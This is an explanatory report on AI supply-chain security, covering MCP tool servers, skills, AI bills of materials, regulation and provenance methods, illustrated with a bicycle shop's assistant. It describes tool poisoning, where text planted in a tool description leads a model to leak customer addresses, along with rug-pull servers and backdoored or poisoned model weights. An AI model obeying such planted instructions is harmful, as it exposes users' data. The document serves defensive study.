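A language model can't reliably separate information from instructions, so anything in a tool's description can influence what the model does. A description might tell the model to use the tool whenever a customer mentions an order number, but an attacker could add an instruction to include the customer's address in every request. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. A scanner that looks for malicious code won't detect it, because the text contains no program code.

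The shop can run a tool server on its own machine, usually from an npm or PyPI package, and pin it like any other package. If it connects to a remote server instead, the operator can change the tools at any time without changing the server's name or address, and the shop has no lockfile entry that would reveal the change. Researchers use the term "rug pull" for a server that works as expected until users trust it and then becomes malicious.

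### How often listed servers change

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected every entry in the public MCP registry in August 2026. The registry held 21,643 servers, the oldest listed for only eleven months. Kraishan could compare what each version advertised for the 8,900 servers that had published more than one.

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
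| Any change in description, packages or remote address | 51.1% |
| A silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination did not | 40.6% |
| A new description | 36.4% |
| A remote address that moved to a different host | 4.2% |

The 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds, because every rewritten description counts as a silent change, even if the developer only corrected a typing error. The 370 servers that moved to another host matter more, because users who had already installed them would send their data to a new destination without a warning from the protocol. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

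These figures leave out the most important kind of change, which is a server rewriting the tool descriptions that the model reads. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so such a change leaves no trace there. The descriptions in the table are the servers' own catalogue entries.

At least half of the servers that changed did so for the first time on the day they were published, so a review at installation can be out of date within hours. Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security finding in their code. Kraishan suggests that both are signs of careless development, and the data can't show that one causes the other.

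### Vulnerable and malicious servers

Estimates of how many servers are unsafe depend heavily on the method. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for suspicious patterns and flagged at least one serious problem in 11.1% of them. Kraishan then checked 294 of the findings by hand and confirmed 56%. For command injection, a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the server, 7 of 42 findings were real. The scanner had reported this flaw in 1.06% of servers, so the corrected figure is about 1.06% × 7/42, or 0.18%. Correcting for each type of flaw in this way lowers the share of servers with a serious problem to about 7.6%.

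Most of that comes from ordinary carelessness, such as a server that accepts connections from anywhere without a password. The scan found no tool poisoning in the 14,353 servers. By contrast, *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports tool poisoning on 47 (11.4%) of the 414 internet-reachable servers its researchers tested in July.

Kraishan searched published source code for obvious hidden instructions and would have missed disguised ones. The other team queried running servers, which it found through internet scans, several catalogues and code repositories. The teams may also have differed on when a pushy description counts as a poisoned one. A finding doesn't prove that the operator meant harm, so the share of deliberately malicious servers could be well below 11.4%. But Kraishan's count of zero applies only to crude attacks in public code.

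Results also vary among the earlier studies Kraishan cites. One found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers, and another identified 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 entries in six catalogues. Kraishan warns that such differences may be due as much to the scanners as to the servers.

Few of these problems appear in the vulnerability records used to protect web packages. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 119 CVE records and confirmed that 24 concerned MCP as of February 2026, most of them rated critical or high. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Both numbers are far below the roughly 1,100 servers that Kraishan's corrected rate implies, so a dependency scanner would miss most of them.

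A server's popularity is a poor substitute for a security check. Kraishan found practically no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of problems in its code. Among servers of the same size and age, popular ones had fewer serious problems, but popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers have more serious problems.

### Skills

A skill packages a whole procedure for an agent, such as how to handle a return. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, define a skill as a description, a workflow, the permissions it needs, the tools it calls, and a record of its origin and version. The agent typically searches a collection of skills and picks one based on how well its description fits the user's request. The agent doesn't see how the skill behaves until it runs the skill.

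An agent skill can become dangerous after someone has approved it. A later version might require internet access that the first didn't need, or replace a harmless tool with a more powerful one. Badhe and Tiwari point out that agents may start using such an update without human review.

As with models, a valid signature doesn't show that a skill's description is accurate. An attacker can also replace a repaired skill with an older, vulnerable version whose signature is still valid. To prevent that, the user's software has to record the newest version it has accepted. Badhe and Tiwari cite an audit of public marketplaces that found security-critical defects in up to a quarter of skills. That figure includes skills with accidental defects, so it is not the share of skills that are malicious.

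### Pinning a tool

Package registries spent a decade developing signatures, provenance records and automatic malware checks. Kraishan says the MCP ecosystem largely lacks all three, though the census did not compare the policies of individual catalogues. Kraishan recommends that the registry store every version of a server's tool definitions, show users what has changed, and require their consent before a server moves to another host.

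Without waiting for the registry, users' software can save a server's address and the hash of its package at the first connection, and warn them if either changes. Security engineers call this trust on first use. It relies on the server being trustworthy at the first connection, just as a lockfile relies on a package being trustworthy when it is first recorded. The software could also save a hash of the tool descriptions and ask for approval again whenever they change.

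Even this covers only what a remote server shows. Its operator can keep the same address and descriptions while changing the code behind them to copy customers' orders. The shop avoids this risk if it runs the order and refund tools itself, from a pinned package with access to nothing else.

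## Can an AI system be given a bill of materials?

An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) can list a model by name, version, producer and hash, much like a package. But it may leave the model out, because CISA's 2026 minimum lets authors exclude files that aren't code, and a file of weights is normally just data. Even if it includes the model, none of CISA's 17 data fields covers the training data or the training method. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists the models and datasets in a system and records how their makers produced them, including which older model each model came from.

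Like an SBOM after Log4Shell, an AIBOM helps operators find affected systems. If researchers discovered poisoned documents in a public dataset, an operator with complete AIBOMs could search for every model trained on that dataset and every model derived from those. Nobody could run such a search for the image generators built on LAION-5B.

### An example for the bicycle shop

This is a shortened AIBOM for the shop's quantized model, in the CycloneDX format and with invented names:

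```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "open-chat-7b-Q4_K_M",
      "version": "3f9c2e1",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9b1d..." }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "open-chat-7b" }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
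        "modelParameters": { "datasets": [{ "ref": "training-data" }] }
      }
    },
    { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "training-data", "name": "unknown" }
  ]
}
```

The hash identifies the exact file on the shop's server. The "ancestors" field lists the full-precision model that the volunteer converted. The training data has its own entry, which here records only that the shop doesn't know what data was used.

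A full AIBOM would cover the rest of the assistant too:

| Part | What the AIBOM would record | Can the shop fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway library and the packages it needs | Names, versions, hashes | Yes, from the lockfile and PyPI |
| Quantized model | Publisher, version, licence, hash | Mostly; the shop can calculate the hash, but some publishers state no licence |
| Base model | Name, version, hash | Only if the volunteer named it |
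| Conversion | Program version, settings, importance matrix | Rarely; publishers seldom record all of this |
| Training data | Datasets, their origin and sensitivity | Seldom; many developers don't publish this |
| Adapter | Publisher, hash, intended base model | Yes, from its repository, although the stated base model may be wrong |
| Retrieval index | Manuals, embedding model, hash | Yes, but from the shop's own records, not public ones |
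| Tool server | Package and version | Yes if the shop runs it; otherwise little more than an address |

The shop can identify nearly everything it runs on its own server. It can find out much less about how other people made those parts, which is the information an AIBOM is supposed to add.

With a closed model, the shop would have even less to record. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft notes that an AIBOM for such a model may contain only generic details, such as the vendor's name, the version and a file hash. Customers of a hosted model couldn't check the hash.

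### CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0

The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe AI components. The OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit, develops CycloneDX with the standards body Ecma. The Linux Foundation hosts SPDX, which added separate profiles for AI and for datasets in version 3.0.

| | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A component of the type "machine-learning-model" | An AI package, a special kind of software package |
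| Dataset | A component of the type "data" | A dataset package |
| Training and limitations | A model card section inside the model's entry | Separate properties of the AI package |
| Link from model to training data | A reference in the model card section | A relationship called "trainedOn" |
| Parent model | An ancestor in the "pedigree" section | A relationship such as "descendantOf" |

CycloneDX and SPDX record similar information but arrange it differently. CycloneDX keeps most of the description inside the model's own entry, while SPDX spreads it over packages and the named relationships between them. A company that receives both kinds of file needs software that can translate between them.

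A field in the format also doesn't guarantee that a program can use its contents. GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, a developer's first attempt at matching AI information to CycloneDX fields, puts details of how a model was created in the model card section or in "properties", which are free-form pairs of names and values. It links to a document for datasheets. Two suppliers could follow this scheme and still produce files that a program couldn't compare.

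### What 97,940 generated AIBOMs contained

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, University of Alabama, July 2026) measures how much of an AIBOM a program can fill in from a model's public page. The researchers started with 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran OWASP's free AIBOM Generator on each. The tool reads the repository's metadata, settings and model card, writes a CycloneDX file and scores its completeness out of 100. The researchers didn't fill any gaps by hand.

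| Category | Points available | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.0 |

The tool then subtracts a percentage if too many important fields are missing, which lowers the average to 54.3. No model scored above 68.7. Even these scores are generous, because the required fields describe the AIBOM file itself and include the format name and a serial number, which the tool can supply for any model. Excluding the 20 points for required fields, the average model earned 37 of the remaining 80.

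The gaps were largest in the fields specific to AI:

| Field | Share of AIBOMs that had it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a source code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Hyperparameters (settings of the model or its training) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
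| Intended use, ethical considerations, information about training | 0% |

Publishers probably aren't responsible for all the empty fields. Intended use is a standard topic for a model card, yet the generator recorded it for none of almost 98,000 models, which suggests that it couldn't extract the field. Most of the fields that never appeared, including "autonomyType" and "informationAboutTraining", have names from SPDX's AI profile, although the generator writes CycloneDX files. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have influenced which fields appeared.

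But the same tool found much more in better-documented repositories. It recorded technical limitations for 49% of the models that named both a paper and a dataset, compared with 7% of those that named neither. If publishers documented their models more carefully, the results would therefore improve even without a better generator. The figure for datasets is much higher than the 7.1% that Jewitt and colleagues found across the whole hub, probably because Erfan and colleagues left out rarely downloaded models.

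Such a score can be misleading. For example, nearly every AIBOM had a description field, but only 211 contained more than placeholder text. A high score isn't good evidence of traceability either. Many of the 269 models that shared the top score were GGUF copies like the shop's, a file type for which Liu and Tsai found no complete conversion records. The fields the researchers report on don't include a hash of the weights or the name of the base model, both of which an operator would need to trace a compromised model.

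### How long should the list be?

Suppliers need to know which fields to fill before customers can compare their lists. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published minimum elements for AI systems. It arranged them in seven groups:

| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | 10 | Author, date, signature |
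| The whole system | 9 | Components, flow of data between them |
| Models | 13 | Hash, licence, training methods |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, sensitivity, hash |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware that the system needs |
| Security | 4 | Protections against attacks, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, uptime |

Much of this comes from ordinary SBOMs. Seventeen of the elements match the 17 fields in CISA's minimum for all software, seven of them with "model" in place of "component". The agencies considered including an AI system's level of autonomy, which could help customers judge how much damage a compromised agent might do. They did not make it a separate element, noting that countries may deal with the question differently.

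The document describes its elements as not mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a paper for the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, object that such a list can hardly serve as a floor. They also complain that the agencies did not involve a wide range of suppliers and users, and that some elements are too open-ended for suppliers to fill in consistently. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, so he has unusual experience of the problem but is also defending an approach he helped to create. (The paper counts 48 elements, but the groups in the published document add up to 50.)

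The objection about the missing obligation is fairly weak. CISA's minimum for ordinary software doesn't create new requirements either, but it sets a baseline that buyers can put into a contract. The G7 document's vagueness is a bigger problem. Its examples under "security controls" range from encryption and physical protection to training a model against attacks. One supplier could write "access controls" and another could attach a long report, and a program couldn't tell which system was better protected.

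Friedman and Leiserson propose starting with a smaller set of fields. For a model, these would be the name, version, identifiers, licence, supplier, original maker, parent models and a hash or similar check. Datasets would have similar entries, plus the sensitivity of the data. Details such as the data's country of origin and how it was cleaned would need more work first. They concede that even in the smaller set, no common scheme exists for describing sensitivity, and a model's parents can be hard to document if someone has merged several models.

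Suppliers also need a reason to produce the lists. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that government buyers begin by requiring each contractor to keep an inventory of its AI components and use it to assess newly discovered risks. The payment card industry already requires a similar inventory for software. Meanwhile, a working group of suppliers, customers and researchers would agree on the minimum contents of an AIBOM. The paper's sample law allows 540 days to set them and another 180 days to make AIBOMs a condition of government contracts, about two years in total.

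An internal inventory would be easier to introduce than a full AIBOM, but customers would have to trust the supplier that it existed and was good enough. Mandatory lists can also fall short. Hamer and colleagues report that participants in earlier industry meetings said SBOMs had become a formality, with companies supplying only the minimum needed for compliance.

### Trade secrets

Friedman and Leiserson expect some of the most useful fields to stay empty for the most widely used models, because many of the largest developers treat their training data and its lineage as trade secrets. Ngo adds that some datasets contain private material, such as patient records. Leaving the fields out would hide the problem, so Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to state what is missing, as CISA already asks them to do for ordinary SBOMs. Under CISA's guidance, customers may treat an SBOM as incomplete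 if its author withholds essential data.

Such a statement helps a customer choose between suppliers, but it doesn't help much after an attack. If the shop's AIBOM marks the training data as withheld, the shop can't use it to check whether the model was trained on a poisoned dataset. The developer could search its own records and tell customers whether it used that dataset. This would keep the rest of the data secret, but customers would have to trust the answer. For some questions, such as whether the data meets European privacy rules, Friedman and Leiserson suggest certificates or independent assessments.

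### Checking whether the list is true

A signature on an AIBOM identifies its author but doesn't show that the contents are true. CISA's minimum doesn't include checks for accuracy or completeness, although CISA suggests that recipients analyse the finished program to find unlisted components. That method works poorly for training data, because a finished model contains no separate copy of its datasets to compare with the list.

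A generated AIBOM can also repeat a publisher's mistakes. If an adapter's configuration file names the wrong base model, a program that copies the name will produce a well-formed but false entry. Software that records the inputs and signs the list during training could prevent some of these errors, but the shop would still depend on the developer to use it.

Even an accurate list has to be matched against records of known vulnerabilities. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that an AIBOM is not sufficient by itself and has to be used with vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Such records are still scarce for models, so even a perfect AIBOM for the shop's quantized model would trigger few warnings today.

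The list can also go out of date quickly. CISA notes that online services change so often that sending customers a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both sides, and suggests that customers request snapshots automatically. Friedman and Leiserson accept that an AIBOM can't capture an agent's behaviour when it depends on retrieved text, outside tools and user feedback.

### What the law requires

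The main EU laws and US federal purchasing policy don't require an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest, because it requires manufacturers to produce a software bill of materials (SBOM). According to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the requirement applies from December 11, 2027, and the law doesn't prescribe a format. The reference entry *Software bill of materials (SBOM)* explains that manufacturers don't have to publish the list but must give it to market surveillance authorities that make a reasoned request. This clause therefore gives customers no general right to see it.

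The Act requires an SBOM to cover only top-level dependencies. For the shop's website, those would be the forty packages the owner chose, not the thousand that those packages depend on. NTIA's 2021 minimum had the same limit, which CISA has since removed. The EU clause also doesn't mention models or datasets, so a manufacturer might argue that weights don't belong in the list. The shop probably wouldn't have to produce an SBOM if it only ran the assistant on its own website, but a company that sold the assistant as a product might have to.

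Under the Act, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 11, 2026, according to Revenera's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The reports go through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The SBOM duty starts 15 months after the reporting duty, but a manufacturer without a component list may have trouble working out which of its products are affected.

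The EU's AI Act has broader documentation rules, but they apply to high-risk systems, and a bicycle shop's support assistant is unlikely to count as one. According to Friedman and Leiserson's summary, Annex IV covers a system's architecture, software components, training methods, datasets, data provenance and tests. That is much of what an AIBOM would contain, although the Act doesn't require one. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system.

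The United States has moved away from uniform rules for software that federal agencies buy. In January 2026, Vought's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, made each agency head responsible for the security of the software on the agency's network. It cancelled two earlier memoranda that had set more standardised requirements across the government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

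Under the new memorandum, agencies may choose contract terms that require a current SBOM on request, according to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*. Ngo overstates this by describing the memorandum as requiring organisations to track components with SBOMs. For cloud platforms, the memorandum advises agencies that adopt such terms to ask for an SBOM of the software running in production. Vendors can therefore still refuse to supply a full SBOM unless the agency writes one into the contract.

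## Why is AI behind: a delay in adoption or a difference in kind?

Researchers and officials explain the gap in three ways. Some attribute it to a delay in adoption, since AI is software and its makers have been slow to take up existing practices. Others think trained models differ from code in ways those practices can't handle. A third explanation is that the people who could close the gap have little to gain from doing so. Better tools and defaults would shorten a delay, but a difference in kind needs new research, and weak incentives need requirements from hubs, customers or governments.

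### AI as ordinary software

In August 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA took the view that AI is behind because of a delay in adoption. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring called AI "a type of software system" and urged its makers to start with existing security practices. They wanted flaws in AI systems to receive CVE identifiers, and SBOMs to list models and the data behind them.

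Lai and Spring accepted that some problems are specific to AI, such as images designed to make a model misclassify them. But they thought these problems matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure, because otherwise an attacker can change a model's output by breaking into the system around it. At the bicycle shop, someone who stole the tool server's credentials could start refunds without tampering with the model.

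Two months later, CISA (2023) and its international partners extended their joint guidance on secure design to makers of AI systems and models. Spring (2024) then proposed adding generative AI to the form that suppliers to the US government use to declare that they follow secure practices.

Google worked out the technical side of the argument in October 2023 by treating a training run as a build and the training data as a dependency. The full comparison looks like this:

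| Ordinary software | AI model |
|---|---|
| Source code and packages | Code for the model's architecture, training framework, datasets, any older model it starts from |
| Build | Training run |
| Package | Trained model |
| Registry | Model hub |

On this view, a model could have the same kind of provenance record as an npm package, with its datasets listed among the inputs. If someone found a flaw in a training framework, the developer could search these records to find which models to retrain. Google thought SLSA needed no special extensions for machine learning, although it wanted more work on how SLSA describes datasets and pretrained models.

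Google's engineers examined the comparison more closely six months later. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, still recommended extending existing tools, but they listed several places where training differs from an ordinary build:

- People can't realistically review a huge dataset after every change.
- Training often consists of improvised steps across several systems, with no single script that describes them all.
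- Some training libraries let engineers add data or code to a run that is already in progress.
- The higher SLSA levels require an isolated build, which is hard to provide for a long run on specialised hardware.

Most of these are differences of degree. A developer can script a training run and record its inputs, but this takes more work than it does for a website. Google's history also suggests that such changes take time. It spent about a decade on internal controls before turning them into SLSA in 2021. It introduced the controls in small steps, and its build service now signs provenance records without extra work by developers.

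The delay explanation also has support among people who buy and run software. At the July 2025 government summit, participants said that systems built on language models are still software, and that anyone who analyses them only as AI misses most of the problem. According to Hamer and colleagues, this was the first of their summits where participants said this. Participants also worried that data scientists, who write many of these systems, may have no security training. But even they were unsure which fields an SBOM for AI should contain at a minimum.

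### Four gaps in the existing tools

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing mechanisms don't carry over to trained models. People can read a script or a prompt template and work out what it does, but a model's behaviour depends on numbers that it learned from data. They name four properties that current AI systems lack:

| Property | What an operator or outsider could do | Why this fails for AI |
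|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Confirm that an artifact is what its maker claims | A repeated training run gives different weights |
| Versioning | Fix a working combination of parts and return to it later | No package manager enforces the match between, say, an adapter and its base model |
| Observability | Notice a change in behaviour and find the part that caused it | Answers get worse without producing an error |
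| Traceability | List everything that an artifact came from and everything made from it | Records of how models derive from datasets and other models are incomplete |

The verifiability gap is the most fundamental. Suppose an attacker takes over a training cluster and plants a backdoor, and the cluster then signs a provenance record as usual. An investigator who repeats the training on clean machines will get different weights, but this doesn't show tampering, because the weights would also differ if the original run had been honest. By contrast, a clean second build could have exposed the tampering in the SolarWinds case. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA only moves the problem, because users then have to trust whoever signs the record.

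The gap in versioning looks more like unfinished engineering. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile that covers the whole system, including its prompts, adapters and indexes. But the shop can't use a lockfile to determine whether a new model is a safe replacement. On npm, a package's maintainers change the first part of its version number to warn developers that an update may break their code. A model's maker can't give an equivalent warning, because compatibility depends on each customer's prompts.

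Cesarano and Monperrus contrast AI systems, which fail silently, with ordinary software, which fails loudly. This contrast often holds for accidents, such as incompatible packages, but attackers try to avoid error messages in any kind of software. Better logs that record which model, prompt and index produced each answer could also close part of the observability gap. It would still be hard to detect that answers had become worse, because many different answers to the same question can be acceptable.

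Their weakest argument is about traceability. They write that SLSA and in-toto, a format for signed records of build steps, can represent only repeatable steps with a single parent. A merged model, which combines the weights of several others, has many parents, but so does a website built from a thousand packages, and Google describes SLSA provenance as listing all the inputs to a build. A provenance record also doesn't require a build that others can repeat exactly. The formats do lack agreed ways to describe datasets, or decisions such as the safety threshold that a model had to pass before release, but standards bodies could add these.

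### Why nobody can review weights like code

If the maintainer of the shop's date library adds a password stealer in three lines of code, Git shows exactly which lines changed, and a reviewer can see that they send data to an unknown server. If an attacker retrains the shop's model to leak customers' addresses, a comparison of the old and new files may show billions of changed numbers, and no reviewer could detect the leak by reading them.

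Google's 2023 post compared inspecting a model to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which means working out what it does without the source code. Chaudhuri and colleagues, however, wrote that engineers can feasibly reverse-engineer an ordinary program but can understand a model only partially, by watching how it responds to a small fraction of the possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible inputs of 20 tokens, so no test can cover more than a tiny part of them.

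Code review also protects people only if someone does it, and one participant in the government summit said that nobody really reviews open-source code. An attacker spent years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, and then added a backdoor, which came to light in early 2024. Once an engineer became suspicious, however, researchers could take the malicious code apart and explain how it worked. They have no equally reliable way to explain a suspicious set of model weights.

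### Who gains from better records?

A developer that could keep and publish good records may still prefer not to. Cesarano and Monperrus give three reasons: the licence for the training data may forbid disclosure, the training method may be a trade secret, and publishing details may expose the developer to legal claims. They expect that regulation or contracts will eventually have to make some disclosure compulsory.

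Developers are also in a hurry. Lai and Spring warned that the pressure to adopt AI would push developers towards shortcuts they would have to fix later.

Most public models also come from a single hub. Siddiq and colleagues cite about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and 69,000 on ModelScope. If Hugging Face doesn't require signatures or complete records, publishers have little outside pressure to supply them. But a single rule there would reach most publishers, so concentration could also speed up change. npm holds a similar position for JavaScript packages, and GitHub has used that position to turn off install scripts by default for everyone who upgrades.

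The remaining incentive is outside pressure. After SolarWinds, the US government issued an executive order in 2021, a memorandum on secure development in 2022 and a declaration form for suppliers in 2023. Participants in the government summit said compliance had largely driven SBOM adoption. No attack on a model or dataset has yet led to a comparable set of rules. The United States has since moved away from uniform requirements, so Spring's proposal to extend the declaration form to AI would now have less effect.

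In the registries that Schorlemmer and colleagues studied, signing changed in response to the registries' own rules, not to news of attacks. An AI equivalent of SolarWinds might therefore do little to increase model signing unless a hub or a major customer then changed its requirements.

### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is correct |
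|---|---|
| Delay | Signing and similar practices spread cheaply once good tools exist |
| Difference in kind | Some gaps remain even when everyone cooperates |
| Incentives | Fully open projects, which have less to hide, do much better |

Signing a finished model takes little work. The OMS standard reuses Sigstore's tools, and NVIDIA already signs its own models. Protecting the steps that produce the model takes more work. Spoczynski and Melara note that models can exceed 1 TB, that hashing time on an ordinary processor grows in proportion to model size, and that every transformation needs a new signature. Google's signing library can sign each checkpoint during training, but Chaudhuri and colleagues left this option off by default because of the delay.

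It is too early to tell whether model signing will spread. The OMS specification dates from 2025, and the available counts for Hugging Face predate it. npm opened provenance to everyone in September 2023, and three years later most of the regularly updated packages in Santos-Grueiro's sample still had none. The slow adoption of model signing so far is therefore compatible with an ordinary delay.

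Chaudhuri and colleagues blamed the low use of Hugging Face's older signing method on key management and slower uploads. Sigstore removes most of the work of managing keys. If publishers still don't sign over the next few years, weak incentives will become the better explanation. Checking signatures is further behind, since *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* found that operators still have to set it up by hand.

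Quantized copies provide the best evidence for a delay in adoption. After supplying settings that the publisher hadn't listed, Liu and Tsai could rebuild seven of eight files exactly. The publisher probably wasn't keeping those settings secret, because it had released the original weights and the importance matrix.

Their survey also suggests that much depends on publishers' habits. Of the 19 model cards that named the version of llama.cpp, 18 came from the standard templates of two publishers. The 198 repositories surveyed belonged to 61 publishers, so a few new templates could fill many of the gaps. A tool called ggufpacker already packages the inputs of a conversion so that others can repeat it.

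Two problems in training fit the explanation that AI differs in kind, because better records and more cooperation don't solve them. Even if a developer publishes everything, as Pythia's did, repeating the training run will usually give different weights, and a backdoor with an unknown trigger can stay hidden.

Open projects give the incentives explanation mixed support. Public training data, like that of Pythia and OLMo, helps people trace a model back to its sources. Tracing a dataset forward to the models trained on it is harder. LAION-5B was also public, but listing the image generators built on it would have required records from everyone who used it.

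Trade secrets are also a poor explanation for many of the blank fields on Hugging Face, where only 7.1% of models named a training dataset. Many publishers there are volunteers who adapted someone else's open model, and they probably leave the field empty because filling it in brings them no benefit. A hub could fix this by requiring an entry, but a company protecting a trade secret would look for a way around the rule.

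### One gap or several?

No single explanation fits every part of the shop's assistant. The table shows which one the evidence supports best for each.

| Component | Best explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary packages | Delay | Lockfiles and scanners work on them unchanged, but Python's defaults are weaker |
| Code inside model files | Delay | Safetensors avoids it, and most new popular models no longer use pickle |
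| Model signatures | Delay, possibly incentives | The tools work, but users have to set up the check themselves |
| Quantized copies | Delay | Most test files matched once the missing settings were known |
| Training runs | Difference in kind | Honest repetitions give different weights |
| Hidden behaviour in weights | Difference in kind | Nobody can read it from the file, and tests cover few inputs |
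| Training data | All three | Many users skip hash checks, web images change for harmless reasons, and developers keep data secret |
| Adapters and retrieval indexes | Mostly delay | A program could check that the parts match, but only tests can show how they behave together |
| Hosted models | Mostly incentives | The provider decides what to disclose and how long to keep a version |
| Tool servers | Mostly delay | The shop can pin a local server, and software could warn about changes to a remote one |

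Two of the explanations can apply to the same component, as signing shows. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* exploits unsigned chat templates, a gap in practice that publishers could close by signing the whole release. But even a complete signature can't show whether a backdoor was introduced during the publisher's own training run.

### Does the comparison flatter the web?

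The comparison so far is somewhat unfair to AI, because it sets the web's best tools against everyday practice in AI. Everyday practice on the web also falls short of those tools. Fewer than half of the npm packages in Santos-Grueiro's sample had provenance, and some vendors still refuse to supply a full SBOM. Few participants in the industry summit could use reproducible builds consistently, and Rahman and colleagues also heard that practitioners couldn't always tell which tools were installed on the GitHub machines that ran their builds.

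Government participants were no more confident. They listed six possible reasons build systems remain insecure, from an unclear goal to tools that are too hard to use, and thought there was evidence for all six. One participant said the organisations responsible can take several months to assign a CVE number. A scanner at the bicycle shop could miss a known flaw during that time.

The shop has not read the source code of most of its thousand npm packages or checked whether anyone else could repeat their builds, so in practice it may know little more about its date library than about its model.

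Some comparisons are also unfair because they match the wrong things. A model with public weights but secret training data is more like a free program without source code than an open-source package. A hosted model is like the shop's payment service, which can also change without an entry in any lockfile. But the payment service is easier to test because the shop knows exactly what a correct refund looks like.

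People already have ways to judge software they can't inspect. Participants in the government summit said that they rely on the vendor's identity and past work for proprietary software. They said that with open-source software, they may not know who the developers are but can see how those developers work. The shop's quantized model offers little of either kind of evidence. An unknown volunteer made it from a model whose training data is secret, and didn't disclose some of the settings used in the conversion.

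The objection narrows the gap where the web's protections exist mainly in theory, but it doesn't remove the gap for weights. If the shop suspected its date library, it could pay someone to read the source code and rebuild the package. Spending the same money on a suspect model would buy more tests, and a model with a backdoor could pass them all.

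## Which new methods are expected to close the gap?

A signature on a finished model identifies its publisher. Users also need evidence of how the publisher made the model, and software that checks this evidence before loading the model. Most methods that could supply these are still proposals or prototypes.

| Method | Status in autumn 2026 | Who has to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check at deployment | Part of a commercial product; a stricter version is under review | Whoever runs the model |
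| Release gate | Design without test results | Whoever runs the model |
| Training in protected hardware | Prototypes | Developer |
| Signed AIBOM made during training | Prototype | Developer or training platform |
| Statistically checked training | Prototype | Developer |
| Lineage attestation | Proposal, partly built into one prototype | Everyone who trains, merges or converts models |
| Lockfile for a whole AI system | Proposal | Application's owner, and providers of hosted models |
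| Vulnerability records for models | Proposal | Researchers, hubs and makers of loading software |

### How the shop's model was made

Cesarano and Monperrus recommend dividing the making of a model into steps and separating the exactly repeatable ones from the rest. A checker can verify a repeatable step by running it again and comparing hashes, while the other steps need an attestation.

For the bicycle shop's quantized model, the division looks like this:

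| Step | Input | Output | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Downloaded documents | Cleaned text, split into tokens | Hash, if the developer saved the documents and the exact programs |
| Training | Prepared text | Base model | Attestation |
| Fine-tuning | Base model, example conversations | Chat model | Attestation |
| Conversion | Chat model | Full-precision GGUF file | Hash |
| Quantization | GGUF file, importance matrix, settings | 4-bit file on the shop's server | Hash, if the volunteer recorded the inputs and settings |

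A checker can trace the shop's file back to the developer's training by comparing hashes. Suppose the file's hash begins with 9b1d. An independent party repeats the conversion and quantization, starting from a chat model whose hash begins with c7a4, and gets a file with the same hash as the shop's. The checker then confirms that the developer's signed record of the fine-tuning lists c7a4 as the output. If it lists a different hash, nothing connects the model the volunteer started from to the training the developer recorded.

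If all the hashes match, the shop no longer has to trust the volunteer. It still has to trust whoever signed the records of training and fine-tuning, the two steps in which the weights acquire their behaviour. Data preparation is also harder to check than it appears in the table. Only someone with access to the original documents can repeat it, and some of the work, such as labelling by hand, may not be repeatable at all.

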